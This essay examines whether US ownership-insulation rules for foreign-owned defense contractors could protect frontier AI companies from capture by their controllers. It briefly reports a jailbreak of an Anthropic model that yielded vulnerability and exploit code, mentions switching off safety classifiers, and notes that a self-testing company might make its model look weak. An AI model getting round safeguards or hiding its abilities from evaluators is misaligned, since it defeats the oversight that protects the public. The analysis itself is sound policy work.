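# Why ownership insulation built for classified defense work may not fit frontier AI companies

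## How does the United States insulate a defense contractor from its foreign owner?

Ownership insulation is a set of legal and organizational measures that let an owner keep its shares but remove its power over specified matters. The US government applies it to foreign-owned companies that do classified defense work. The government welcomes foreign investment in the defense industry because the money helps keep the industry healthy. But a foreign owner could use its position to obtain military secrets or to interfere with work that its own government dislikes. Under the compromise, the owner keeps the company, and government-approved Americans take over some or all of the owner's say in how the company runs.

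These arrangements are part of the National Industrial Security Program, which sets common rules for contractors that handle classified information. According to the preamble to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), before work on a unified program began in 1990, about 21 agencies imposed their own requirements, and two of them might require different safes for the same document. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) now clears and supervises most contractors. In 2020 it oversaw about 12,500 cleared entities, counting subsidiaries and branch offices separately. A company comes under the rules when it needs access to classified information for a government contract.

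### The legal test

The government first decides whether a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The test is in the federal regulation 32 CFR 2004.34(a), listed in the eCFR as *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*. A company meets the test if a foreign interest has power over how the company is run, and if using that power could expose secrets to people who are not cleared to see them or could harm the company's work on a classified contract.

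The foreign interest's power may come from shares, a contract, influence over the choice of even one director, or something similar. The foreign interest may hold it through a chain of other companies. The power counts even if the foreign interest has never used it, as long as it could be used later.

So the test covers many kinds of foreign power over a company, but only harm to classified information or classified work. A foreign lender or a large foreign customer can put a company under FOCI without owning any shares, and the remedies in the regulation include paying off problem debt and finding other sources of income. A foreign parent that ruins the company's civilian products or treats its staff badly does not meet the test unless the damage extends to classified information or work.

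The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018) defines a "foreign interest" as a foreign government or its representative, a business organized under another country's law, or a person who is not a US citizen or national.

In each case, DCSA considers the record of espionage against US targets, the company's record of obeying US security law, the sensitivity of the information, the size of the foreign stake and any foreign government's share in it. The agency may refuse a clearance if it cannot identify a foreign holder of 5 percent or more, such as an investor behind a hedge fund, according to the Department of Defense's manual for officials, *National Industrial Security Program* (2014).

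A company under FOCI cannot gain a clearance until it has agreed on a remedy with DCSA. A company that already has a clearance may keep it while negotiating in good faith, provided that no classified information is at risk. If a foreign takeover closes before the parties have an acceptable plan, DCSA invalidates the clearance, and the company can neither receive new classified material nor bid for new classified contracts. Companies that depend on such contracts therefore have a strong reason to settle early.

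### The ladder of instruments

The remedy for foreign ownership usually takes one of five forms, which DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* lists from least to most severe. All but the least severe are mitigation agreements, which are government-approved and limit the foreign owner's role so that the company may handle classified information.

| Instrument | When DCSA may use it | Who sits on the board | Who votes the foreign-owned shares | What the owner keeps |
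|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The foreign holder has too few votes to elect a director | The existing directors, none of them from the foreign holder | The foreign holder | Its shares and votes |
| Security control agreement | The foreign holder has a right to board representation but does not control the company | At least one outside director, alongside the holder's representative | The foreign holder | Its votes and its representation |
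| Special security agreement | The foreign owner effectively owns or controls the company | Three outside directors, one or two cleared officers, and one or two representatives of the owner | The owner, while outside directors monitor its decisions | Its votes, a minority of seats and a voice in the business |
| Proxy agreement | The foreign owner effectively owns or controls the company | Three proxy holders and the directors they choose | The proxy holders | Legal title, dividends and approval of a few major decisions |
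| Voting trust | The foreign owner effectively owns or controls the company | Three trustees and the directors they choose | The trustees | The financial benefit and the same approvals, but not legal title |

DCSA illustrates the less restrictive measures with examples of small stakes. If a British national owns 10 percent of the voting stock and cannot appoint a director, the company needs only a board resolution. The board names the shareholder, certifies that it can keep that person away from classified information, and renews the certificate every year. If a Danish corporation owns 25 percent and has a right to a board seat, the company needs a security control agreement, which requires an outside director. That director must be a cleared US citizen who lives in the United States and has no prior tie to the company or its owner.

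Under a special security agreement, the owner still votes its shares and has representatives on the board, called inside directors. They may debate budgets, prices and strategy like any other director, but they may not see classified information without authorization, and the Department of Defense requires outside directors to outnumber them. In exchange for this lighter treatment, the company accepts restricted access to "proscribed information", which covers Top Secret material, certain intelligence, special access programs, communications security material and nuclear data protected under the Atomic Energy Act.

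A proxy agreement goes much further than having outside directors watch the owner, because proxy holders take the owner's place. They vote its shares as if they owned them, sit on the board, and appoint or remove the other directors. The current rules, in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), leave the owner only "the status of a beneficiary". The company must have the organization and finances to survive without its parent. In exchange, it may compete for any classified work, however sensitive. A voting trust works in almost the same way, except that the trustees also take legal title to the shares.

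DCSA's template *Proxy Agreement* sets out how proxy holders are chosen, though individual agreements can differ. The owner proposes the first three proxy holders, subject to DCSA's approval. When a seat later falls vacant, the remaining proxy holders nominate a successor. The owner may veto the nominee without giving a reason, but it may not suggest its own candidate. If it vetoes three nominees in a row, the third takes the seat once DCSA approves, unless the owner appeals to the agency for reasonable cause.

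The owner cannot dismiss a proxy holder over a business disagreement. It can remove one on its own only for gross negligence or willful misconduct. It needs DCSA's permission to remove one for breaching the agreement, which includes failing to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests. The template requires proxy holders to act in the US national interest and, where that allows, in the interests of the company and its shareholders.

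Five decisions still need the owner's approval, in DCSA's overview of the proxy agreement:

- selling off the company's assets or a large part of them;
- pledging or mortgaging its stock;
- merging, consolidating or reorganizing it;
- dissolving it;
- filing for bankruptcy.

The template covers these in four clauses and words the second as a limit on mortgaging the company's assets. Any of the five steps could destroy or transform the owner's investment, which is presumably why the government lets the owner decide on them. The owner can initiate these steps as well as veto them. If it requests one in writing, the proxy holders must consult it to make sure that the step complies with US law, then do what is necessary to recommend, authorize or approve the step. The owner of a company under a proxy agreement can therefore still bring about the company's sale or closure. It can also sell its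 own shares, as long as DCSA receives notice before anyone signs.

### Supervision inside the company

Every instrument stricter than a board resolution requires a government security committee, a permanent board committee that oversees classified and export-controlled matters. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, and any directors who are cleared officers of the company. The owner's representatives cannot serve on it. A facility security officer advises the committee on classified information, and a technology control officer advises it on exports. Management picks the security officer but needs the committee chair's agreement to appoint or replace one, which makes it harder to remove an officer whom management finds inconvenient.

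Much of the committee's work is policing contact with the parent. Under the proxy template, a designated proxy holder must approve each business meeting between people from the two companies in advance, wherever it takes place. Purely social meetings require only a written report afterward. An electronic communications plan maps the networks that the companies share and the ones that the parent cannot enter. The plan must also guard against the use of email and calls to influence classified work. The parent may not recruit the company's employees without the committee's consent. The two companies may not share premises, and they need approval to share employees or services.

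Each year the company sends DCSA a compliance report. In it, the company describes how it is carrying out the agreement, discloses any breaches, deliberate or not, and explains what it has done to prevent more. Under the proxy template, the report also lists every transfer of classified or export-controlled information to the parent, the legal authority for each transfer, and the names of foreign creditors and significant foreign sources of income. DCSA meets the committee at least once a year to discuss whether the arrangement is working.

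The agreements have a five-year term. Under the proxy template, if the parties have not agreed on a replacement by the end of the term, the old agreement continues for thirty days at a time. The government can impose further safeguards during the term. If the company materially breaches the agreement, the government can transfer its classified contracts to another firm at the company's expense, cancel them, revoke the company's clearance or bar it from government contracting. A template shows what DCSA asks for, but not how faithfully companies comply.

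### Four requests to a radar maker

If a British group wholly owned a US company that makes military radars, the two least restrictive arrangements would not be enough, because the group would control the company. DCSA would look to a special security agreement, a proxy agreement or a voting trust. The choice between a special security agreement and a proxy agreement greatly affects what happens when the parent wants something from the company.

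Both agreements leave the foreign parent its profits, so it receives any dividend the contractor's board declares. Under the special security agreement, the parent's inside directors can argue for a dividend at board meetings but don't have enough votes to force one. Under the proxy agreement, the parent may receive financial reports, send written questions about them, and raise the matter at its yearly meeting with the proxy holders, but its requests aren't binding. If the board withheld income for no good business reason, the parent might have grounds to ask DCSA to remove a proxy holder.

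The special security agreement gives the foreign parent one or two board seats, for directors who have no clearance and take no part in the government security committee. Under the proxy agreement, the parent gets no board seats, and after naming the first three proxy holders, it cannot nominate anyone else.

The parent's engineers might ask for the design of a new radar. Owning the company does not entitle the group to the design under either agreement. But both agreements forbid only *unauthorized* access, and the US government can authorize access to an export-controlled design through a license or an exemption. The State Department (2024) created an exemption for defense trade among Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, along with a list of technologies that do not qualify. A later notice in the Federal Register describes the exemption as covering transfers between "authorized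 users" inside the three countries. Whether it covers the radar design depends on whether the British group is an authorized user, whether the radar is on the excluded list, and whether the transfer meets the exemption's other conditions. If the design goes to Britain under the proxy agreement, the next annual report must record the transfer and its legal basis.

Finally, the parent wants the radar maker to bid for a Top Secret contract. Under the special security agreement, this may require a national interest determination, a finding that the company's access to such material is consistent with US national security. Under the procedure in the Department of the Air Force's staff handbook, *National Interest Determinations* (2023), only the government can start the request, though the contractor may help prepare it. The program manager assembles a file on the owner, the work and any other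 ways to get the work done. DCSA adds assessments of the foreign ownership and the intelligence threat. For Top Secret material, a senior acquisition official makes the decision.

The company needs no determination if its ultimate parent and every company in between are located in the National Technology and Industrial Base, a legal grouping of the United States and certain partner countries. A single holding company located elsewhere would end the exemption. If the official refuses to make a required determination, the government can change the contract, move it to another firm, or consider a proxy agreement or voting trust.

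If a proxy agreement is already in place, nobody needs to make that finding or get the parent's permission. The proxy holders decide whether to bid, and the parent may learn little about the contract beyond its effect on the accounts.

### Why the idea might appeal to someone worried about AI

A frontier AI company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains AI models at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Training is a largely automatic process that adjusts an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored as computer files and, together with the model's design, make up the working model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, or train it further and remove restrictions that the company built in.

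Like any firm, a frontier AI company has controllers, meaning people or bodies that can decide what it does through votes, board appointments, contracts or finance. The fear of capture is that one of them might use the company's models for private ends. A dominant owner could order staff to skip a safety test, demand a private version of a model without the usual limits, or have the model favor the owner's business or political interests. Controllers have more to gain from such misuse as models become more capable. Ordinary company law offers limited protection because a majority shareholder can usually replace directors who refuse to go along.

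The proxy agreement addresses that weakness. The investor keeps the returns, while people with no tie to the investor cast the votes and cannot be removed for saying no. Contacts are recorded in writing, and an outside agency reads the records. Pandya (2026), in *A Controlling Interest*, a comparison of foreign-investment rules in eleven jurisdictions, draws on the legal scholar Andrew Verstein, who writes that boardrooms "have quietly become instruments of national defense" and argues that these devices do insulate boards from shareholders in defense contracting.

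Pandya argues that governments accept insulation measures in place of domestic ownership because the measures give them control. On that reading, insulation transfers power over a company rather than removing it. The FOCI test does not mention AI, so applying the method to AI companies is an argument by analogy that depends on how closely an AI company's circumstances resemble the radar maker's.

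### What the defense rules take for granted

The rules assume that the dangerous owner is foreign. An American individual is not a "foreign interest", however rich or reckless. The remedy is therefore to give the foreign parent's votes to US citizens who have security clearances and no connection with the parent.

They also assume that the secret information can be clearly separated from the rest of the business. The government has marked certain information as classified, and a contract identifies the work that needs it. A special security agreement depends heavily on this separation, because it lets the owner take part in the business while keeping the owner out of the classified program. For example, the radar maker's parent can discuss next year's budget without seeing how the radar works.

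The proxy template also describes a company whose business is supplying US government agencies, and the contractual penalties for a material breach take that business away. Losing it is a serious threat to a company with few other buyers, but would matter less to one that could do without the government's money.

The timetable is built for slow change. The committee meets quarterly, the compliance report is annual and the agreement lasts five years. When a national interest determination needs another agency's consent, that agency has thirty days to respond. These intervals cause no great difficulty when the product is a radar that takes years to develop and stays in service long afterward.

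Finally, the rules rely on the government being trustworthy. DCSA approves the proxy holders, and the Defense Department makes the final decision on how to interpret the agreement. The proxy holders' first duty is to the US national interest, and the template offers them no separate protection against a government that misuses its position. A company that disputes the finding that it is under FOCI, or the remedy DCSA wants, appeals to the agency's own director.

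## What brings a company under these rules, and would an AI company meet the test?

DCSA examines a company's owners when a government agency or another contractor wants to give that company access to classified information. It has no general power to inspect the ownership of American companies. The need for access is the classification trigger, and a frontier AI company does not create that need by training models with private money and selling them to the public.

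### From a classified document to a mitigation agreement

The process starts when an authorized official classifies information and an agency decides that it needs outside help to work with that information. A company cannot apply for a clearance by itself. An agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company and show that it needs access. DCSA then investigates the company, which must disclose its foreign shareholders, directors, lenders and customers on the SF 328 form. DCSA asks for a mitigation agreement or a board resolution only if it finds that the company is under FOCI.

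The operating manual in the eCFR defines a classified contract as any contract, license, agreement or grant that the contractor cannot perform without access to classified information, even if the contract document is unclassified. The rules also apply where a contractor has no need to know classified information but physical barriers cannot reasonably stop its staff from seeing or overhearing it. This might include a crew that repairs the cooling system in an intelligence agency's computer room.

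An AI company can sell to the military without necessarily coming under the rules. If it delivers a copy of its model and the Army runs that copy on a classified network the company's staff never use, nobody at the company has access to classified information, and the sale may not require a clearance. If the Army instead wants the company's engineers to maintain the model on that network, or to train a special version on intelligence reports, both the engineers and the company need clearances. DCSA would then look at who owns the company.

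A company that turns down classified work is never examined by DCSA, and one already in the program can leave by giving up its classified contracts. An AI company with millions of other customers could do this much more easily than the radar maker. A controller who disliked scrutiny could tell the company to decline the contract, so the person the safeguard is meant to restrain can decide whether it applies.

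### Why a privately trained model is not normally classified

The government could remove that choice if it could classify the model itself, since the company would then need a clearance to hold its own product. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, governs most classification and does not allow this for an ordinary commercial model. An official may classify information only if it is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government. The official must also have classification authority, place the information in one of the order's listed categories, and be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. One category is scientific and technological matters relating to national security, so a very capable model could easily qualify by subject. The order still excludes an ordinary commercial model because the government does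 not own or control it and did not have it made.

The order defines "control" as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, and a license to use a company's model gives the government no such authority. The 2006 edition of the operating manual applied the same principle to information that contractors developed on their own. The government could classify such information only if it incorporated classified information the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquired a proprietary interest in it.

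Companies cannot classify their own work from scratch either. Under the current manual, contractors make only "derivative" decisions, which carry over a classification from source material or government guidance. Weights trained on secret intelligence reports would probably have the same classification as those reports, while the public model the engineers started from would stay unclassified. Even the less restrictive category of "controlled unclassified information" excludes information that a private firm keeps in its own systems, unless it came from the government or was produced or held on the government's behalf.

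The government could bring a model within the order by commissioning or buying it. But that would make the government the model's customer or owner, which is a much bigger step than regulating the company that made it.

Nuclear information is the main exception. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of possible limits on AI development, describes how the Atomic Energy Act restricts it. The act's category of "Restricted Data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (such as plutonium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has removed from the category. The data need not come from the government, and no official has to decide to classify it. A university physicist's new bomb design is therefore secret from the moment of its creation, or "born secret".

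This act's definition covers only nuclear subjects, so a model that could reproduce a nuclear bomb design might raise difficult questions under it, but one that is merely very good at programming or persuasion would not.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work, but it operates through the patent system. If a defense agency concludes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. In peacetime the order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it. The inventor can claim compensation. Mark and Scher note that a 1917 law already let the Commissioner designate certain privately developed patents as secret.

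An AI company can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 by not applying for a patent. It has little reason to describe its weights in an application, since it can protect them as a trade secret. Even if it did apply and received a secrecy order, the order would control disclosure of the invention but wouldn't change who may vote the company's shares.

### Could Congress make AI research classifiable?

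Mark and Scher treat the Atomic Energy Act as a usable precedent for AI, but they find that no agency currently has authority to classify AI research. They expect courts to require a clear grant from Congress under the "major questions doctrine", which the Supreme Court relied on in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The doctrine requires an agency to have explicit authorization to decide matters of great economic or political importance. They also doubt that a president could rely on the Defense Production Act, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense, while a classification scheme would restrict access.

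A new statute would solve the problem of authority but raise a First Amendment problem. Classifying research forbids its publication in advance. Lawyers call this a prior restraint, and courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take their test from Justice Stewart's concurring opinion in that case, under which the government must show that publication will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

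Only one court has directly considered information that is born secret. In 1979 a magazine called *The Progressive* planned an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and a federal district court in Wisconsin blocked publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on the question, and the district court's decision does not bind other courts.

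Mark and Scher think restrictions on AI research would be harder to defend than restrictions on bomb designs. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known, whereas in September 2025 Mark and Scher could point to no case of AI causing comparable destruction. Their objection could weaken if new evidence appears. If a published technique led directly to a disaster, a judge might well let the government suppress the next such technique.

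Mark and Scher expect model weights to get less protection than research. Engineers write training algorithms in readable code and discuss them, much as cryptographers discussed the encryption program in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, where a federal appeals panel treated the program's source code as expression. Weights instruct a machine, and people do not use them to explain ideas to each other. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which they say the appeals court declined to protect.

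*Bernstein* supports them less than they suggest. In its 1999 opinion, the court expressly left open whether object code counts as expression, because Bernstein's program was in source form. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one. Comparing weights to object code is still sensible, but no court has settled the matter.

Secrecy would also restrict a frontier AI company's speech less than a magazine's, because a company that already guards its weights is not trying to publish them. But everyone who handled the weights would need a clearance, which would be a problem because many AI researchers are not US citizens. The company might also demand compensation for the restrictions on its property.

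Mark and Scher are concerned with the spread of dangerous models and research. If the main worry is a company's owner, much of the First Amendment difficulty comes from using classification as the trigger. Congress could instead pass a law directly requiring certain AI companies to appoint outside directors or transfer an owner's votes to proxy holders. Such a law would restrict voting rights and contracts without taking away anyone's right to publish. Mark and Scher note that courts apply a lenient test to limits on the freedom to contract, requiring only that the rule be rationally connected to a legitimate government interest. Owners would have a hard time presenting the law as censorship, though they could still argue that it took their property without compensation.

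### The extension to unclassified contracts

Congress has begun to separate the ownership rules from classification. Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 extends ownership checks to other Pentagon suppliers. On May 7, 2026, the Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) proposed a rule to write those checks into its contracts.

The proposal would apply to contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million, whether or not they involve classified work. A bidder would have to submit an SF 328 to DCSA and identify its beneficial owners, the people or entities that ultimately own or control it. If the buying office found a risk the company could reduce, the company would have to agree to a remedy when it received the contract and carry it out within 90 days. Contracting officers could not award, modify or extend a covered contract unless DCSA's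 system listed the company as eligible.

For companies without a clearance, the proposal also covers harm beyond that to classified information and work. Such a company could be under FOCI if a foreign interest's use of its power might create a risk to national security, compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes", or damage the company's ability to perform the contract. An unclassified AI model that the military relies on could fit that description.

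DCSA would have less authority here than it has over classified work. According to its *National Defense Authorization Act, Section 847*, the agency grants clearances under the classified program, but under section 847 it issues no authorization and instead gives information on risks to the office that decides on the contract. The remedies could still be just as strong. King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts* (2026), a law firm publication, warns that contractors may need special security agreements, proxy agreements or voting trusts. If so, companies that handle no classified documents could end up with boards like the radar maker's.

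The Department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 entities, 57 percent of them small businesses. It started with the 3,774 companies that won awards above $5 million in an average year from 2022 to 2024, excluding purely commercial awards. It then multiplied that number by two assumed bidders per award and five assumed subcontractors per winner. This gives a higher total than adding the 7,548 bidders to the winners' 18,870 subcontractors, which would give 26,418.

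DCSA's yearly FOCI cases would rise from about 2,000 to 41,000, according to an estimate repeated by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The security vendor ISI's *FOCI Expansion Rule* (2026) puts the new total at more than 40,000. DCSA had just over 470 people working on industrial security in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. DCSA says it has the resources for the new work and plans to hire.

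The public could comment on the proposal until July 6, 2026, and the Department received 36 comments. On July 27, King & Spalding described the final rule as still pending and its timing as uncertain. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) anticipated a final rule by the end of the year, and ISI reported that DCSA expected it by October 1. These dates may slip, since the Department originally planned to finish the rule in 2021. The final rule could also change the proposed terms.

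### Would the rule cover a Pentagon purchase of a commercial AI service?

Suppose the Pentagon pays $50 million for a year's access to the same AI service that a company sells to banks and law firms. The price is well above the threshold, but the proposed rule excludes commercial products and services. Procurement law generally treats a service as commercial if the seller offers it on the open market on ordinary terms. The standard AI service would almost certainly count as commercial, even with small changes for a military customer. A model built specially to select targets probably would not, and the company selling it would have to go through the new checks.

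Despite the exclusion, a "designated senior DoD official" may apply the rule to a commercial purchase after determining that the contract involves a risk to national security because of sensitive data, systems or processes. An AI service could easily fit, since soldiers and analysts would regularly enter sensitive information into it.

It is hard to predict how often the Department of Defense would use the exception. When it published the proposal, the Department had not designated the official, and it assumed in its cost estimate that no purely commercial award would be subject to the rule. But it also argued that the risk lies in the company's ownership and "not necessarily what is being procured", and that leaving out all commercial purchases would undermine the purpose of the law. That reasoning would support using the exception often.

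The proposal contains no criteria for the official's decision and no procedure for announcing it, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026). The proposal also leaves unclear whether the official would decide contract by contract and whether a company would receive notice or could appeal. CODSIA (2026), a council of defense industry associations, asked the Department to name the official and define the process. Government contract lawyers and procurement groups also complained that the commercial exclusion was unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*.

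Whether the rules apply also depends on the form of the deal. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI under its "other transaction" authority, which lets it pay for prototypes largely outside the ordinary procurement regulations. The proposed rule would amend those regulations, so its clauses would not automatically appear in such an agreement, though officials could negotiate similar terms. The Department's separate internal instruction on section 847 is somewhat broader. According to DCSA's summary, it covers research assistance awards above $5 million as well as contracts.

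The rule probably wouldn't cover the $50 million purchase unless the official intervened. Even then, the company would have to make a disclosure to the Pentagon but might not have to do anything more. It would need a mitigation plan only if its ownership posed a risk that the Pentagon wanted reduced, and it would still meet the FOCI test only if a *foreign* interest had power over it.

### Triggers that do not depend on a government contract

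The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for security risks, even if the company does no classified work and has no government contract. It can examine any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. It can also examine some smaller investments in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gains a board seat, access to important technical information or a say in certain decisions. CFIUS can negotiate conditions with the parties, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to sell.

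A frontier AI company could be subject to these smaller reviews because of the personal data its users share or because of its technology. The definition of critical technology draws on export controls, which the Commerce Department used in June 2026 to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. If a foreign state's investment fund bought 8 percent of the company and a board seat, CFIUS could probably review the purchase. It can also review a completed deal that nobody submitted for approval, as it did after TikTok's owner bought Musical.ly.

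But CFIUS can review only transactions that involve a foreign party. It cannot review an American founder's slow accumulation of votes, and it may also be unable to review a passive foreign investor's small stake if the stake carries no special rights.

The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule from October, would require Americans to report some transactions involving foreign technology companies and would prohibit others. Wiley Rein's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* describes the proposal as an expansion of the existing restrictions. These rules do not regulate control of American AI companies, but the version that took effect in 2025 is interesting because it combines a financial trigger with a technical one, the amount of computing used to train a model.

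Other AI laws also use training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations performed during training. Lawmakers write these numbers as powers of ten because they are so large.

| Measure | Training compute threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | The developer reported its training activities and safety test results to the US government |
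| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce that risk |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | 10²⁶ operations | The developer publishes information about new models, with further duties if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| US outbound investment rules (in effect from 2025) | 10²³ operations | US investors must report certain investments in Chinese developers, and above 10²⁵ operations they may not make them |

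A compute threshold would cover a frontier AI company regardless of its owner's nationality or whether it sold anything to the government. A company also knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before the run begins. This advance notice helps with ownership measures, because finding independent directors and rewriting a charter takes months.

But compute is an indirect measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and Mark and Scher cite research suggesting that advanced development may eventually move onto less specialized hardware. A fixed compute threshold would miss efficient developers and bring in more and more ordinary companies as computing became cheaper.

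Capability thresholds are closer to what people fear. They would bring a company under supervision once its model could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out how the companies handle dangerous abilities, and Mark and Scher describe them as incomplete but ready templates for defining such risks. However, testers cannot measure an ability until the model has acquired it, and by then a controller may already have access to it. A company that ran its own tests would also have a reason to make the model look weak. If an agency wrote the criteria, it would have to be able to defend them in court against the charge that they were arbitrary.

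None of the four measures in the table limits an owner's votes, so using their thresholds to decide which companies need ownership insulation would be new. Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. The Atomic Energy Act bars the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from licensing a commercial reactor if the commission knows or has reason to believe that a foreign interest owns, controls or dominates the applicant, though Congress relaxed this in 2024 for many allied countries. A company comes under this rule by applying to run a reactor, even if it never sees a classified document or sells anything to the government, so it cannot avoid the rule by turning down a contract. No federal statute requires a comparable license to train a frontier model.

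## Can the sensitive part be walled off when it is the product itself?

A foreign group can own the radar maker without learning its secrets because those secrets are kept in a clearly defined part of the business. Foreign defense groups usually put their American classified work in a separate US subsidiary with its own board. BAE Systems, Inc., the US subsidiary of a British company, operates this way under a special security agreement. The subsidiary holds the clearance, and the companies must formally exclude the parent from classified information.

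The subsidiary also has internal boundaries. Engineers may see a classified document only if they have a clearance and need it for their work. Documents stay in approved safes or rooms, and classified computers have their own networks.

Selling the product does not undermine the arrangement either, because the Air Force receives a finished radar and the company knows who its few customers are.

At a frontier AI company, the sensitive asset is the model, and almost everyone works with it. Customers send it requests, salespeople demonstrate it, programmers use it to write software, and much of the budget pays for the computing that trains and runs it. If the company walled off the model, little of the business would be left outside. But some of the company's assets are much easier to keep from an owner than others.

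### What the company would have to lock up

The weights are the easiest part to separate. Most customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), which sends their request to a server where the model runs and returns only the answer. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when it sells access this way. An investor doesn't need a copy of the weights to collect its returns, so the company could withhold them from its owner much as the radar maker withholds the design from its parent.

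Walling off the sensitive part becomes harder if the owner also supplies the computers. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, provides some of its computing, and sells its models through Amazon's own cloud service. A proxy agreement forbids the radar maker to share premises with its parent, but an AI company may keep its most valuable files in its investor's buildings. Some chips can protect data from the machine's operator even while a program is running, but the company would then rely on that technology, and on someone competent to check it, instead of on a separate building. Google DeepMind is an even harder case, because Google's parent company owns it outright and Google builds its models into search, email and phones.

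Training code is difficult to separate from the company's other software. Many engineers edit the same programs, and a modified version of the code that produced the last public model may train the next one. But an investor rarely has a reason to read any of it, so the company could bar the owner's staff from all of its code.

Research insights are much harder to contain. A useful training method may take one sentence to explain, and researchers carry such ideas in their heads. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Companies can limit who hears about a project, and the Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun letting only approved staff discuss some projects. Such limits slow research because people cannot learn from their colleagues' failures. The limits matter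 most when the owner develops competing models, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do while investing in other AI companies.

An owner with private access to an unreleased model would have an advantage over everyone else. The company can restrict the model to a list of accounts, but its staff need it for testing and often use it in their daily work.

An unrestricted model is also difficult to keep apart from the public one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. An important part of the safeguards is classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect harmful requests and block the answer. A radar maker would need a new design and production line to build a more dangerous radar, but staff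 at an AI company could get much of the way to a more dangerous model by switching off the classifiers on the one they already sell.

A frontier AI company cannot separate customer access from its business, because it makes its money by selling that access. But it can control access for each account. It could give an owner the same service as any paying customer, with the same safeguards and usage records, and refuse anything more.

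Even if the company protected all five assets, the owner would keep much of its influence through ordinary management. The radar maker's parent can join a budget debate without affecting how the radar works. In an AI company, the budget largely determines how much computing goes into the next model and how much time staff spend testing it. An owner who had never seen the weights could still shape the model by setting a launch date. A special security agreement lets the owner keep its say in these business decisions.

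### The order of June 12

In June 2026 the US government tried to keep two AI models away from foreigners while leaving Americans free to use them. This is the closest so far to a test of whether a company can restrict access to its main product by nationality.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

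The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a license before exporting the two models or giving any foreign person access to them. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees, but not to lawful permanent residents. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

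Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, explaining that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An email address, a payment card and an internet location do not reveal citizenship, so a French engineer working in Texas may look the same as an American colleague. For corporate customers, Anthropic would have needed information about each employee who used the service. It could name every organization with access to Mythos 5 but had to turn off that model too, presumably because those organizations also employed foreigners.

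On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter that let more than 100 US companies and government agencies use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the exemption, which covered the listed organizations "and their foreign national employees", as well as Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

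The government had stopped trying to restrict access by nationality and was now restricting it by employer. A foreign engineer at a listed company could use Mythos 5, while an American at an unlisted company could not. This was much easier to administer because Anthropic only had to check a list of organizations and could let each one control its own staff's access.

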